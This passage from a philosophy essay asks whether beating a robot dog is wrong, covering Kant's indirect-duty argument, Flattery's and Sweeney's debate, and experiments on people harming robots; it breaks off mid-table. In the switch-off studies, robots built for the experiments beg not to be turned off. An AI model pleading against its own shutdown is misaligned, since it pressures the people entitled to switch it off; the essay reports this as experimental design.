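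This seems to answer most of what Danaher says. Smids can agree that a designed being might feel pain, since his point is about how well the design explains the behaviour. Dogs bred for loud yelps still feel pain when someone kicks them, but an engineer can make a robot yelp without making it feel anything. The alien wife is not a counterexample either, because nobody built her to imitate affection. If her husband discovered that a company had scripted all her endearments, he would have much more reason to wonder whether her affection was real.

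Danaher counts brain activity as behaviour because scientists can observe it, but engineers can also observe a robot's software, often in far more detail. If a brain scan counts as evidence, it is hard to see why the program that produces the yelp should not. Accepting the program as evidence would bring Danaher's theory close to Smids's view that people should use all the evidence they have.

Danaher's test might still be the right one for a machine whose workings nobody understood and whose behaviour nobody had deliberately designed, but today's robot pets would probably fail it. A beaten dog may limp for days, guard the sore place and avoid the person who beat it, whereas an Aibo registers a scolding. Danaher suggests in his paper that the threshold may be fairly low and that some robots may soon cross it, or may already have done so, but in his reply to Johnson and Verdicchio he says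 that present robots do not automatically get an animal's status.

### Recent arguments about AI sentience

When Smids wrote, hardly anyone took seriously the idea that an existing machine might feel something. More people do now, mostly because of the large language models behind chatbots. Berg (2025) argues in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* that there is now too much evidence to reasonably dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AI systems are conscious.

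Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, do not rule out artificial consciousness but judge it unlikely in current neural networks because of how they are built. Sandle (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*, reports that the philosopher Thomas Nagel dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots, while the AI company Anthropic is introducing safeguards against abusive treatment of its models. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious", and suspects that people often use such statements as shorthand for moral positions.

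Very little of this uncertainty applies to a robot such as Moflin. The dispute is about some of the most complex software in existence, whereas Moflin has only its simulated mood. If that were enough for sentience, many video game characters would be sentient too.

Robot pets that talk are a less clear case, since some may rely on a language model running in a distant data centre. Even if that model were conscious, hitting the plush cat would not necessarily hurt anything. The blow might reach the model as a line of data, or not at all, and the same model might be talking through thousands of other cats at the time. If the model could be distressed, something the owner says might be as likely to distress it as a blow. Consciousness would also not be enough on DeGrazia's account, which requires pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

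Tests for consciousness are not much help with robot animals. DeGrazia describes one, devised by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner, in which an examiner asks a machine about ideas that seem hard to grasp without being conscious, such as an afterlife or leaving one's body. To make the result more convincing, the examiner restricts what the machine can learn beforehand about human consciousness. A machine that passed would be a strong candidate for consciousness. But a conscious spaniel would fail, so nobody could conclude much from a robot spaniel's failure.

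### Caution under doubt

Some philosophers argue that people should give a machine the benefit of the doubt. According to Bryson, Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that it is safer to err on the side of caution, because trivialising a sentient being would be so bad. DeGrazia compares advanced robots with the lobsters that people boil alive. It is hard to know whether lobsters feel pain, but that does not excuse the people boiling them from asking.

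Let *p* be the probability that a robot can feel, *h* the harm that a beating would do to it if it can, and *c* what its owner would lose by leaving it alone. The owner has a reason to leave it alone if *p* × *h* is greater than *c*. Someone who wants to beat a robot dog loses very little by not doing so, which makes *c* tiny, so even a minute chance of sentience might seem reason enough to leave it alone.

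But if a minute chance of sentience is enough, the argument also applies to Roombas and phones, since nobody can completely rule out that they feel something. To avoid this result, the argument has to require some positive evidence of sentience. DeGrazia holds that the duty to investigate begins when robots are advanced enough for consciousness to "seem possible", and current robot pets are arguably not that advanced.

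Caution is also useless without some idea of what would be bad for the machine. If lobsters feel anything, their biology gives people reason to think that boiling water hurts them. A robot dog's yelp is no evidence that a blow hurts it, because the engineers could have attached the same sound to a pat on the head. If the robot did have experiences, a blow might be unpleasant, pleasant or neither, so nobody knows whether the harm *h* is a harm at all, let alone how large it is.

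Caution can also have serious drawbacks when it requires the owner to do more than refrain from hitting the robot. Smids points out that people who mistakenly credit a robot with moral status may spend time and money on it that could have gone to other people. In an extreme case, someone might risk their life to rescue the robot.

### Bryson on what robots take from people

Bryson's chapter, "Robots Should Be Slaves", has a deliberately provocative title, but she explains that by slaves she means servants that people own, not human beings. Her main argument is about the time and attention that people could waste on robots, both of which she considers precious. People can keep up only so many relationships, and she suspects that radio, television and computer games have already absorbed much of the energy that people used to put into each other. A robot companion is similarly tempting, because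 its owner can switch it off when he is tired and delete its memory of anything embarrassing he does.

Bryson would judge whether an attachment to a robot is worthwhile by looking at how much time and money the owner spends on it, what he gives up to do so, and whether the benefits outweigh what he and anyone he neglects lose. She would let people name and pet their robots, but wants them to understand that robots are machines and to spend on them what their usefulness justifies "but not much more".

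Bryson also argues that manufacturers are obliged to build robots that nobody could owe anything to. They should mass-produce the bodies and continuously back up each robot's memories elsewhere, so that nobody in a burning building hesitates between saving a person and saving a robot. Aibo, whose memories are stored online, already meets part of this standard. But some Roomba owners turn down a replacement, which suggests that Bryson's solution may underestimate how people get attached.

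Whether robots take anything from people depends on what their owners would otherwise have done. Nothing in Wang Yimeng's story, for example, suggests that her Ropet replaced a friend. Bryson concedes that isolated elderly people are healthier with a companion such as a dog, and that strong attachment to a robot may in some cases benefit both the owner and society. The Japanese trial with Paro had limits, but it gives no sign that residents lost any care to the seal.

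Real dogs take time and money from people too, but few people think dog owners are doing something wrong. The obvious explanation is that the dog benefits. Bryson can accept this explanation, but then her argument depends on the premise that robots do not feel. It shows that wrongly treating robots as sentient would waste people's time and money, but gives no new reason to think that robots aren't sentient.

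Darling suggests that concern for robots might spread to other creatures instead of competing with concern for them. If people notice that they feel sorry for a machine, they may find it harder to ignore how they treat animals that can suffer. This is more a hopeful guess than a finding, but Bryson's claim that affection for robots disadvantages other people is not well established either.

Her argument is against giving robots too much, which is very little reason to beat them. An owner who leaves his robot dog alone takes no time or money away from the people in his life.

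### The verdict on the unseen beating

On the properties view, the man has not wronged his robot dog. It has no interests, so he had no reason to hold back for its sake. Bryson says that someone can abuse a robot only as they might abuse a car, a piano or a couch, by damaging it wastefully. If the man broke the robot, he at worst wasted an expensive possession.

Danaher might question the premise that the man knows the robot feels nothing, because he denies that anyone could know this about a robot that consistently behaved like a dog in every relevant way. If the man's robot behaved that well, Danaher would say that he had wronged it. The man is much less likely to have wronged an Aibo, or any other robot a person could have bought in 2026. Caution doesn't count against him either, since it depends on doubt about whether the robot feels anything, and the case rules out that doubt.

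Many people will still feel that something is wrong with what he did. Smids attributes at least part of this feeling to social responses that are part of human biology. Robots that make eye contact and follow people's movements trigger these responses, even in people who have just heard how the machine works. The feeling may therefore show more about the person who has it than about the robot.

But the careful version of the properties view leaves one way to criticise the man. It allows reasons that come from beings with moral status other than the robot, including the man himself and his sister's dog. If beating the robot makes him more likely to hit the dog, he has a reason, for the dog's sake, not to beat the robot.

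## Kant's argument about the dog, applied to robots

Immanuel Kant thought that nobody can wrong a dog, but that a man who shoots his faithful old dog still does something wrong because he damages himself. This argument doesn't require the dog to have moral status, so someone who agrees that the man with the robot dog has not wronged the robot might use the same argument to explain what is bad about the beating.

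### The worn-out dog

Kant denied that people have duties to animals because he thought only a being with a rational will can bind anyone to a duty. If a woman owes her neighbour something, the neighbour's will binds her. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* quotes the passage in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) where Kant draws this conclusion about animals. He adds there that people who believe they have duties to other beings are mistaking duties "with regard to" those beings for duties to them. Kant accepted that dogs can feel, but he did not think that feeling pain gave a dog any authority over its owner.

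In the *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant told his students that animals are not self-conscious and exist only as a means to human ends. But he thought that because animals resemble people in some ways, treating them well was practice for treating people well. If a dog has served its master long and faithfully, its service is like a human servant's and deserves a reward, so its master should keep it until it dies, even when it is too old to work. A master who shoots it instead fails in no duty to the dog, since "the dog cannot judge", but he damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show to other people. Kant warned that someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

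Kant illustrated the warning with *The Stages of Cruelty*, four engravings by William Hogarth from 1751. As Kant describes them, a child pinches the tail of a dog or cat, grows up to drive his cart over a child, and ends as a murderer. Kant also said that butchers and doctors in England did not sit on juries, because being used to the sight of death had hardened them. Neither example is good evidence, since Hogarth made up his story to teach a lesson, and a rule about juries would show only that people believed butchers were hardened.

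Kant allowed some harm to animals. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he lets people slaughter animals quickly and painlessly, and make them work within the limits of their strength. He condemns agonising experiments that serve only speculation when there is another way to find out. In his lectures he concedes that experimenters who use live animals may have a praiseworthy aim, which can justify their cruelty, but he does not excuse cruelty for sport.

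Kant also thought that people should be grateful to an old horse or dog for its service, "just as if they were members of the household", though he said that this gratitude is, strictly speaking, a duty to oneself. He thought a master who throws out his donkey or dog because it is no longer useful shows "a small mind". He would presumably have said the same of the college that wanted to serve Bill and Lou as hamburgers.

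### Things that cannot feel

Kant's indirect duties also cover things without feelings. In the same part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he argues that wantonly destroying beautiful things in inanimate nature, such as crystals, goes against a duty to oneself. It weakens the readiness to love something without wanting to use it, a feeling that is not itself moral but helps to prepare people for morality.

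In the lectures, Kant gives a different and more ordinary reason. People need "pay no heed to the thing itself", but they should not destroy anything that still has some use, because somebody else may want it. For a robot dog, as for a television, this is only a reason against waste.

The later reason is more useful to anyone who wants to extend Kant's argument to robots, because it shows that he thought we could have indirect duties concerning things that don't feel. But it does not by itself establish such a duty concerning robot dogs, since they are not part of nature and a man who beats one is hardly attacking nature's beauty. He might instead damage his sympathy for creatures in pain. A defender of the argument has to show that hitting a robot can do this, and Kant's example of crystals does not show it.

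### Danger to others or a duty to oneself

Kant's remarks support two arguments, which people easily run together because in both of them cruelty makes a person harder.

On one reading of Kant, cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes later wrongs to people more likely, roughly as drunk driving is wrong because it endangers others. On the other reading, a person who is cruel to an animal breaches a duty to himself to preserve and develop the feelings that morality draws on, even if he never goes on to hurt anyone. Toby Svoboda calls the first reading traditional and defends the second. In his view, Kant prohibits animal cruelty and the wanton destruction of plants because they violate a person's duty to increase his own moral perfection.

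In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from a 1974 book, the American philosopher Robert Nozick mentions a case that separates the two readings. Someone who knows he is the last person on earth cannot go on to wrong other people. If he torments a seagull, the first reading gives no reason to object, but the second does.

The second reading has better support in Kant's texts. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) points out that section 17 of the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second half of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, is the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant authorised. The lectures survive only as students' notes. Section 17 describes cruelty to animals as contrary to a person's duty to himself, because it dulls his "shared feeling of their suffering".

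But Kant adds that this feeling is worth keeping because it is part of people's natural make-up and greatly helps them treat one another morally. So although the duty is to oneself, at least part of its purpose is to help one treat others well. Defenders of the second reading therefore have to explain why the last person on earth should keep a feeling that can no longer serve this purpose. Svoboda's discussion of moral perfection suggests an answer, that it is better to be sympathetic whether or not anyone benefits, but readers who don't share Kant's belief in duties to oneself may find this unconvincing.

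Both readings depend on cruelty having an effect on people. The first requires that it change what they do, while the second requires only that it change what they feel. The second claim is weaker because someone can lose much of his pity and still never hit anyone, out of principle or fear of the police.

### Darling and Flattery extend the argument

The best-known application of Kant's argument to machines is Darling's *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012). She summarises Kant as holding that people's actions towards non-humans reflect their morality, and that "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons". She writes that this "logically extends to the treatment of robotic companions".

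Her summary contains two ideas. The first is that cruelty reflects the morality a person already has, and the second is that cruelty makes him inhumane. Kant believed both. He told his students that one can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals, which is the first idea, but his argument about the shot dog uses only the second.

Kant's argument also extends to robots less automatically than "logically" suggests. In the lectures Kant says that people have duties towards animals if the animals' acts are analogous to human acts and "spring from the same principles". A dog that waits at the door for its owner probably does so from something like affection. An Aibo that waddles up to its owner looks much the same, but a program makes it do so. A robot may therefore fail Kant's test as he worded it. His modern followers have to replace it with a looser test, which a robot passes if it seems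 to act as a feeling creature would.

Tobias Flattery, a philosopher at Wake Forest University, makes this change explicitly. In 2023 Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, set out the argument in three steps. It concerns sentient-like robots, meaning those that look and behave like feeling creatures, whether or not they feel anything:

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
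2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

Treating a robot "badly" means treating it in ways that would be wrong if it had moral status. Flattery adapts the argument from one about animals, replacing "animals" with "sentient-like robots".

Flattery assumes premise 2, the moral premise, as an obligation that other considerations can outweigh. It is plausible in that form, but weaker than it looks. A third glass of wine or a stressful job such as policing makes some people more likely to treat others badly, yet few people think that everyone has to give up both. Flattery uses these examples when he considers turning the argument into law. How much reason premise 2 gives someone therefore depends on how large the increase is and what they would lose by avoiding it. Anderson, whom Flattery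 quotes, thinks that people should treat such things respectfully if there is "any chance" that their behaviour towards humans might suffer. This seems too strict, because it would also rule out swearing at a printer. But an owner who stops beating his robot dog gives up almost nothing, so even a small increase in the danger to other people is reason enough to stop.

Premise 1 is the empirical one, so thinking about Kant cannot show whether it is true. Flattery calls it plausible but admits that he cannot adequately defend it, and he knew of no study showing that people who treat robots badly come to treat humans badly as a result. A carry-over is any such effect of how someone treats robots on how they later treat people or animals.

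Premise 1 is about people who *regularly* treat robots badly, but the word "regularly" is missing from the conclusion, which therefore covers more than the premises support. The premises also mention only harm to humans, as Kant would have wanted, but anyone who thinks that animals have moral status can add harm to animals. This may well make the argument stronger, because a robot dog looks and sounds more like a dog than like a person, so it is easier to imagine bad treatment carrying over to real dogs than to people.

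Flattery's version of the argument follows the first reading of Kant. On the second reading, the argument would be that people who regularly treat such robots badly dull their own sympathy, and that they have a duty to themselves not to dull it.

### "Animals suffer and robots do not"

Several critics reply that robots differ from animals in the most important respect, because animals can suffer in ways that robots cannot. David Levy, who has written about the ethics of conscious robots, concludes from this difference that the comparison with animal rights gives no sound basis for robot rights. Johnson and Verdicchio make the same objection to indirect arguments in particular.

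As it stands, the objection that robots can't suffer misses Kant's argument. Suffering is a good reason not to beat a dog, but it wasn't Kant's reason. He thought that the dog could suffer but that its owner owed it nothing, and he was concerned with the effect on the owner. Flattery points out that his own argument assumes that robots feel nothing. If robots could suffer, most of the people who use the argument would no longer need it, because they could appeal to the suffering directly.

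Still, cruelty might harden people only when the victim suffers. Kant wrote about a *shared* feeling of the animal's suffering, and nobody can share a robot's suffering if it has none. A man who beats a dog has to ignore what he knows is pain, but a man who beats a robot dog may have nothing to ignore if he is sure it feels none. This is a better objection than Levy's, and it depends on what people believe about robots rather than on what robots are like.

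### Sweeney on what people believe

Sweeney (2022) develops the objection in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*. People think that a dog yelps because it is in pain, but they explicitly believe that pain is not what makes a robot yelp. So a man who gets used to hitting robots has not got used to hitting things he believes can feel, and it is unclear why the habit should affect how he treats a dog or a child.

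Levy worried that children who watch their parents scream at a robot or hit it might conclude that it is acceptable to treat people this way. Sweeney answers that children also see their parents hit a laptop when it crashes, and nobody expects them to draw that conclusion. Children would draw it from the treatment of robots only if they already put robots in the same category as people, at least in some respects.

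Sweeney thinks that Darling puts robots in the wrong category by comparing them with pets. She prefers to think of a social robot as a machine with a fictional character laid over it, partly by its designers and partly by its owner's imagination. When a Roomba gets stuck under the sofa, its owner may feel much as he did when his gerbil got stuck in its tube. But being stuck mattered to the gerbil, while the Roomba's frustration is fictional. People are used to having strong feelings about fiction. They cry at a film and laugh about it a few minutes later, and they don't make important decisions out of sympathy for its characters. Sweeney suspects that distress at seeing a robot damaged fades in a similar way, unlike distress at seeing a living thing hurt.

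Flattery replies that belief has less influence than Sweeney supposes. He thinks the carry-over would work roughly like this. When a robot yelps and shrinks away, the person hitting it has a moral reaction, such as pity or reluctance. If he regularly suppresses this reaction, it weakens. The same reaction normally helps restrain him when he deals with people, so he ends up treating them worse. This can happen even if he doesn't believe the robot is in pain. The reaction has to be fast, because people have no time to deliberate about every encounter, so it responds mostly to how things look and sound.

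Flattery supports this by citing people who were reluctant to hurt robots, or got angry when others did, though they almost certainly knew the robots felt nothing. He can also use it to answer the question about the laptop, since a laptop does not yelp.

His evidence mostly concerns the start of this process, which Sweeney can accept. She agrees that people pity robots, just as they pity characters in films, but she doubts that suppressing this pity has a lasting effect. That depends on what a person learns by suppressing it. He might learn to ignore yelps in general, or only the yelps of this machine, in which case his pity for real dogs would be unaffected. Knowing that the robot feels nothing may not stop him wincing, but it could still determine which of these he learns.

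People do sometimes learn the narrower lesson. A nurse who vaccinates children has to carry on while they cry, and presumably does not become indifferent to crying children at home. Knowing that the injection is good for them seems to keep her work separate from the rest of her life, and the man's knowledge that his robot feels nothing might do the same for him. However, the man just keeps hitting the robot, whereas the nurse also exercises her sympathy by comforting the child afterwards.

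The comparison with films also has a weakness, because people in a cinema only watch, while the man hits the robot himself, with a stick or his fist, and can feel it give way. Violent video games are a closer comparison, though researchers disagree about their effects and the characters have no bodies.

Flattery considers a related objection from Robert Sparrow's work on sexual violence against humanlike robots. According to Sparrow, such acts can make real violence more likely only if they represent it. If so, a man who beats a robot dog without thinking of dogs does not become more likely to hurt real ones. Flattery replies that either people unconsciously represent living creatures whenever they hit something that resembles one, in which case every such beating meets Sparrow's condition, or they don't, in which case their moral reactions to robots show that the condition is false. But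 even if people react morally to robots without representing living creatures, it doesn't follow that hitting robots would change them without such a representation, and Sparrow's condition is about that change.

Flattery shows that Sweeney's objection does not refute premise 1, but he does not show, or claim to show, that the premise is true.

### Nozick and the person who keeps the line clear

Nozick's objection is older, and he aimed it at the argument about animals. Suppose it were all right to do anything to an animal. Then killing animals would not seem to make someone more dangerous to persons, if they understood this and kept the line between animals and persons clearly in mind. Nozick asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around, and whether a man who enjoys hitting a baseball is any more likely to hit someone's head with a bat. The man surely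 understands that people differ from baseballs, and this ought to prevent what Nozick calls "spillover".

Nozick thought that animals count for something in their own right. If someone knew that snapping his fingers to music would kill 10,000 contented cows, Nozick would say that he shouldn't do it, for the cows' sake. This view also makes spillover less puzzling. If hurting an animal is bad in itself, someone who gets used to it has got used to doing something bad, and might well do other bad things more easily.

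A defender of robots cannot explain spillover this way, since hitting a robot is supposed to be harmless in itself, which makes the robot more like the baseball than the cow. Nozick's objection is therefore harder to answer for robots than for animals.

An act can be harmless in itself and still form a bad habit. A trainee surgeon who practises careless stitches on a rubber dummy does the dummy no harm, but she may then stitch her first patient carelessly, even if she knows the difference between a patient and a dummy.

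The rest comes from Flattery's account of moral reactions. A baseball does not cry out when the bat hits it, so the batter has no reluctance to overcome or wear down. A robot dog that yelps does make most people reluctant to hit it. Nozick's clear line is a belief about which things matter. If Flattery is right that reactions do not depend much on beliefs, a person could hold that belief firmly while his reactions grew weaker. He would notice the damage only later, when he was angry or in a hurry and relying on his reactions instead of thinking about which things matter.

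This explains how a carry-over could happen, but Nozick might be right to doubt it for some people. He grants that whether spillover happens is an empirical question, and he limits his puzzle to sophisticated people who can draw distinctions and act on them. Flattery's premise is only about most people. Both could be correct if a calm, clear-headed owner could beat his robot dog without ill effect but most people could not.

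Such an owner would be an exception to the first reading, but perhaps few people can safely assume that they are one. Someone who beats a robot dog in a rage is not keeping any distinction in mind. And a person whose sympathy is slowly fading would have trouble noticing, because he would have to miss a feeling he no longer has.

Nozick's puzzle still partly applies to the second reading. This reading does not depend on a carry-over to how people act, so the question about butchers and murder does not affect it. But it does depend on the claim that hitting the robot dulls the owner's sympathy, and Nozick could ask why it would if the owner knows that there is nothing in the robot to sympathize with. The answer again has to be that sympathy responds to appearances.

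### Protecting robots for people's sake

Some philosophers think that even a successful version of the argument would protect robots for the wrong reason. Coeckelbergh has written that concern for a thing should be based at least partly on that thing's own well-being or status, not only on ours. Gunkel objects that Darling's proposal is "thoroughly anthropocentric and instrumentalizes others". John-Stewart Gordon considers it a great weakness that the robot itself gets no moral claim.

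People made this complaint about Kant long before there were robots. Arthur Schopenhauer accused him of recommending pity for animals merely as practice for pitying people, and *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* describes a dispute about his view of animals that has continued ever since. According to Levine, in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, even Christine Korsgaard, a major Kantian, rejects his reasoning about the shot dog and denies that the wrong lies in the man's neglect of his duties to other people. Wilson (2023), in *Kant, anthropocentrism, and animal welfare*, defends Kant, arguing that he was right to centre his moral theory on humans and that he still has grounds for protecting animals.

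The complaint is hard to reject in the case of dogs. Suppose psychologists discovered that people who beat dogs became gentler with one another. On the first reading, Kant's argument would then support beating dogs. Almost anyone would take this as proof that the argument had left out the dog, which matters most.

Suppose psychologists discovered the same thing about robot dogs. If robots feel nothing, it is much less obvious that the argument has left anything out. A company could sell robots for the purpose, and people who found this distasteful would have to explain who was worse off. This is more or less Flattery's reply. The argument assumes that only sentient beings have moral status and that robots are not sentient. Given those assumptions, a robot is not an "other" whom anyone could wrongly use as an instrument. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reject the assumptions, but that is an objection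 to the properties view, not to the indirect argument.

The critics have a point about the word "rights". Flattery uses it for any protection a society gives something, by law or by custom. In that sense a robot dog could have rights, and so could a listed building. Many people use the word for something a being can claim on its own behalf, and the indirect argument gives robots no such claim. Coeckelbergh still seems to think an indirect argument is worth having, since Flattery lists him among the writers who have defended one to some extent.

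### The man alone with his robot dog

On the first reading, the man's evening at home is bad to the extent that it makes him more dangerous to others. It doesn't matter that he owns the robot. Levy's worry about setting a bad example doesn't apply because nobody saw him, but he can still form a habit. If Flattery is right about moral reactions, his knowing that the robot feels nothing doesn't settle the matter either.

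The man's best defense is that he beat the robot only once. Premise 1 is about people who regularly treat robots badly, and a single beating might have no measurable effect on anyone. He would have a stronger reason to stop if he did it every Friday. A defender of the argument can reply that every habit starts somewhere, and that the man loses nothing by not starting this one. This is a fairly weak reason for caution unless the effect in Premise 1 turns out to be real.

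On the second reading, the man is at fault for what he did that evening, even if he is always kind to his sister's dog afterwards. How much he is at fault depends on what sort of duty he has. Kantians call a duty perfect if it leaves people no choice about when to comply, and imperfect if it leaves them some choice. Kant put section 17 at the end of his discussion of perfect duties to oneself, and if the man's duty is of that kind, one evening is enough to breach it. Flattery classifies the duty not to treat animals badly as imperfect. In that case, a man who generally takes care to preserve his sympathies might be allowed an occasional lapse, much as someone with a duty to give to charity need not give to every collector.

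Kant's remarks on experiments suggest that the man's purpose matters as well. An engineer who kicks a four-legged robot to test its balance has a respectable aim, and is probably thinking more about how the robot moves than about its feelings. The man at home has no such aim, and if the yelping amuses him, his case is closer to what Kant called cruelty for sport.

On both readings, the beating is objectionable because it wears down the man's sympathy. The objection is therefore strongest against a man who winces at every yelp and forces himself to continue. It is weaker against a man who feels nothing when the robot yelps, since he has no reaction to suppress and may do himself no further damage. This is awkward, because most people would think worse of the unmoved man. On Svoboda's version of the second reading, he at least has a duty to improve himself, and Svoboda recommends kindness to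 animals as an effective but optional way to do so. But that duty gives grounds to criticise him for lacking sympathy before the beating, not for anything the beating did to him.

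## How people respond when a robot animal is hurt

People often wince when somebody hurts a lifelike robot, and many are reluctant to hurt one themselves. For about 25 years, researchers have tested this by asking people to hit robots, give them electric shocks, switch them off or watch others mistreat them. Even people who know a robot feels nothing can be reluctant to hurt it. But the reluctance is often weak, and most adults do so when an experimenter tells them to.

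### Children and owners with Aibo

The first studies used the robot dog Aibo. In 2001 and 2002, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues let 80 children aged about three to six play with an Aibo and with a stuffed dog of roughly the same size (*Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*). They asked the children questions such as whether it was OK to hit each dog, and used video to count what the children did to it. The children's answers about the two dogs were similar. On average, 63 percent gave Aibo some moral standing and 67 percent gave it to the stuffed dog. But the children hit, squashed or threw the stuffed dog 184 times and Aibo only 39 times.

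The children may have been gentler with Aibo because it seemed more alive, but fear could also explain it. They started or backed away from Aibo 143 times, compared with once for the stuffed dog, and children are less likely to throw something they are wary of. Aibo was also hard, and presumably less fun to throw.

*What do children make of robot dogs?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a later study in which Gail Melson and her colleagues gave 72 children, aged 7 to 15, 45 minutes each with an Aibo and a live Australian Shepherd. The children clearly knew which was the real dog, and they prodded Aibo and picked it up as they would an object. Yet they were no more likely to say it was OK to hit Aibo than to hit the live dog.

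Across all the moral questions, the children gave moral standing to the live dog 86 percent of the time and to Aibo 76 percent of the time, according to *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012). Kahn had worked on both Aibo studies, and he and his colleagues warn that the Aibo figure is hard to interpret. Two of the five questions asked whether it would be OK to destroy an unwanted Aibo or throw it in the garbage, and a child might say no simply because that would waste a $1,500 machine.

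Adult owners seemed much less inclined to give Aibo moral standing. *Hardware companions?* (Friedman, Kahn and Hagman, 2003) analyzed 6,438 postings in online forums about Aibo. About 60 percent attributed mental states to the robot and about as many described a social rapport with it, but only 12 percent gave it moral standing, for instance by saying that it deserved respect. That figure may understate how many owners thought Aibo had moral standing, since people in a hobby forum have little reason to discuss whether it is wrong to hit one.

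### Adults told to shock, hit or switch off a robot

*Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes an experiment in Eindhoven that copied Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people believed they were giving a man electric shocks whenever he made a mistake. In the new version, a robot took the man's place, shaking its arms and complaining that the shocks hurt. All 20 adults who took part continued to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 percent in the version of Milgram's experiment being copied. Some felt sorry for the robot but still continued when the experimenter urged them to. Because everyone reached the maximum, the experiment could not show which participants were more reluctant.

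Bartneck and Hu gave 25 students a small crawling robot that followed the beam of a flashlight. After three minutes the experimenter handed over a hammer and told them to kill the robot, supposedly to stop it passing its "genes" to the next generation. Students hit the robots that followed the light well about a third as many times as those adjusted to follow it badly. Several students objected, one saying "This is inhumane!", and almost all of the students recorded with sound giggled or laughed.

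Bartneck and Hu acknowledge that they couldn't measure how long anyone hesitated, because the camera recorded no sound for two-thirds of the students. They also note that the number of blows is ambiguous, because a student who felt sorry for the robot might have hit it once, very hard, to get it over with.

An earlier experiment, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), did measure hesitation. People played a board game for eight minutes with help from iCat, a robot with a movable face, and were then told to switch it off. They already knew that this would erase its memory and personality forever. The robot begged them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. All of them switched it off, taking an average of 34.5 seconds if the robot had been clever and agreeable and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Only 38 people in four groups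 remained after exclusions, and some of the slower ones may just have wanted to hear what the robot would say next.

Slashdot's *New Study Finds It's Harder To Turn Off a Robot* describes a later experiment in which some people did refuse to switch a robot off. Of the 43 volunteers who heard a small humanoid robot called Nao plead to stay on, 13 left it on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had not pleaded.

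### A dinosaur and a bug called Frank

Pleo is a robot baby dinosaur with green rubbery skin and large eyes. It whimpers and squirms when someone holds it up by the tail. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues in Germany showed 40 people videos of a person either petting a Pleo or torturing it. The Pleo purred and babbled when petted, and cried and choked when tortured, according to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*. The torture videos raised viewers' physiological arousal and made them feel worse, and their reactions were related to how empathetic they generally were. Viewers who had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand reacted much like those who had never seen one.

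The study's main weakness is that choking noises are unpleasant whatever makes them. In a follow-up, 14 people watched similar videos of a person, a robot and an inanimate object while in a brain scanner (Nature World News, 2013). Violence against the person produced a stronger brain response than violence against the robot.

Darling also used Pleos in a workshop she ran with Hannes Gassert at a conference in Geneva in 2013. Darling (2021), in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, recalls that about 30 adults in five groups named their robots and dressed them up for a fashion show. After nearly an hour, the organisers told the participants to punish the Pleos, then showed the groups a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. Everyone refused. One woman took out her Pleo's batteries and sheepishly explained that she wanted to spare it the pain. Another agreed to smash a rival group's robot to save her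 own, but stopped mid-swing and petted it. A man finally struck his group's Pleo with the hatchet after the organisers threatened to destroy all five robots.

Darling had expected at least a few people to say it was just a robot. But she doesn't regard the workshop as science. There was no comparison group, the participants could see one another refuse, and the robots were expensive.

In a later experiment, described in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug, a simple toy that scuttles like an insect, and then strike it with a mallet. The toy moved for half the participants and lay still for the other half. Some people first read a short text introducing the toy as Frank, who was friendly, easily distracted and fond of the colour red. Others read about a nameless "object" that had escaped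 from the building the week before and behaved oddly since. The rest read nothing.

People who read nothing hesitated for an average of 3.5 seconds before striking the Hexbug toy. Those who had read about Frank hesitated for 5.4 seconds, and those who had read about the object for 6.1. In an interview, *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (Lalji, 2015), Darling emphasised the name Frank and his backstory. But people hesitated at least as long after reading the text without a name, so the name may have contributed nothing. Reading a text had a clear effect only when the toy lay still, perhaps because a Hexbug's movements are too simple to fit a story about its personality.

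More importantly, hesitation varied with empathic concern, a questionnaire measure of how readily someone feels compassion for others. People in the upper half hesitated for 6.4 seconds and those in the lower half for 3.6. This suggests that at least some of the hesitation came from sympathy, since someone needn't be especially compassionate to be reluctant to break a toy.

Similar reactions occur outside laboratories. In *The Veterinarian's Vet Ethics*, Simon Coghlan retells a story about a six-legged US military robot, modelled on a stick insect, that cleared landmines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he couldn't bear to watch the robot drag itself along on its last leg. In August 2015 vandals in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a robot that had hitchhiked across Canada with the help of strangers, and many people expressed sorrow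 and anger online. Videos of engineers kicking the doglike robot Spot had upset viewers earlier that year. Such stories are weaker evidence than the experiments, because people who don't care about a broken robot rarely write about it.

### Three robots and 201 viewers

The most detailed recent evidence is from October 2025, when Yang and colleagues found that viewers talked more about the abuser's character when the robot was more human-like. Each of the 201 participants saw one of three videos, about 35 seconds long. They rated how human and how eerie the robot seemed, and how angry and guilty they felt, while software used a webcam to count their brief facial expressions of anger. Higher numbers in the table mean more of each.

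| Robot | What people did to it | Humanness | Anger | Guilt | Angry expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider: six mechanical legs, no face | Broke off its legs one by one | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
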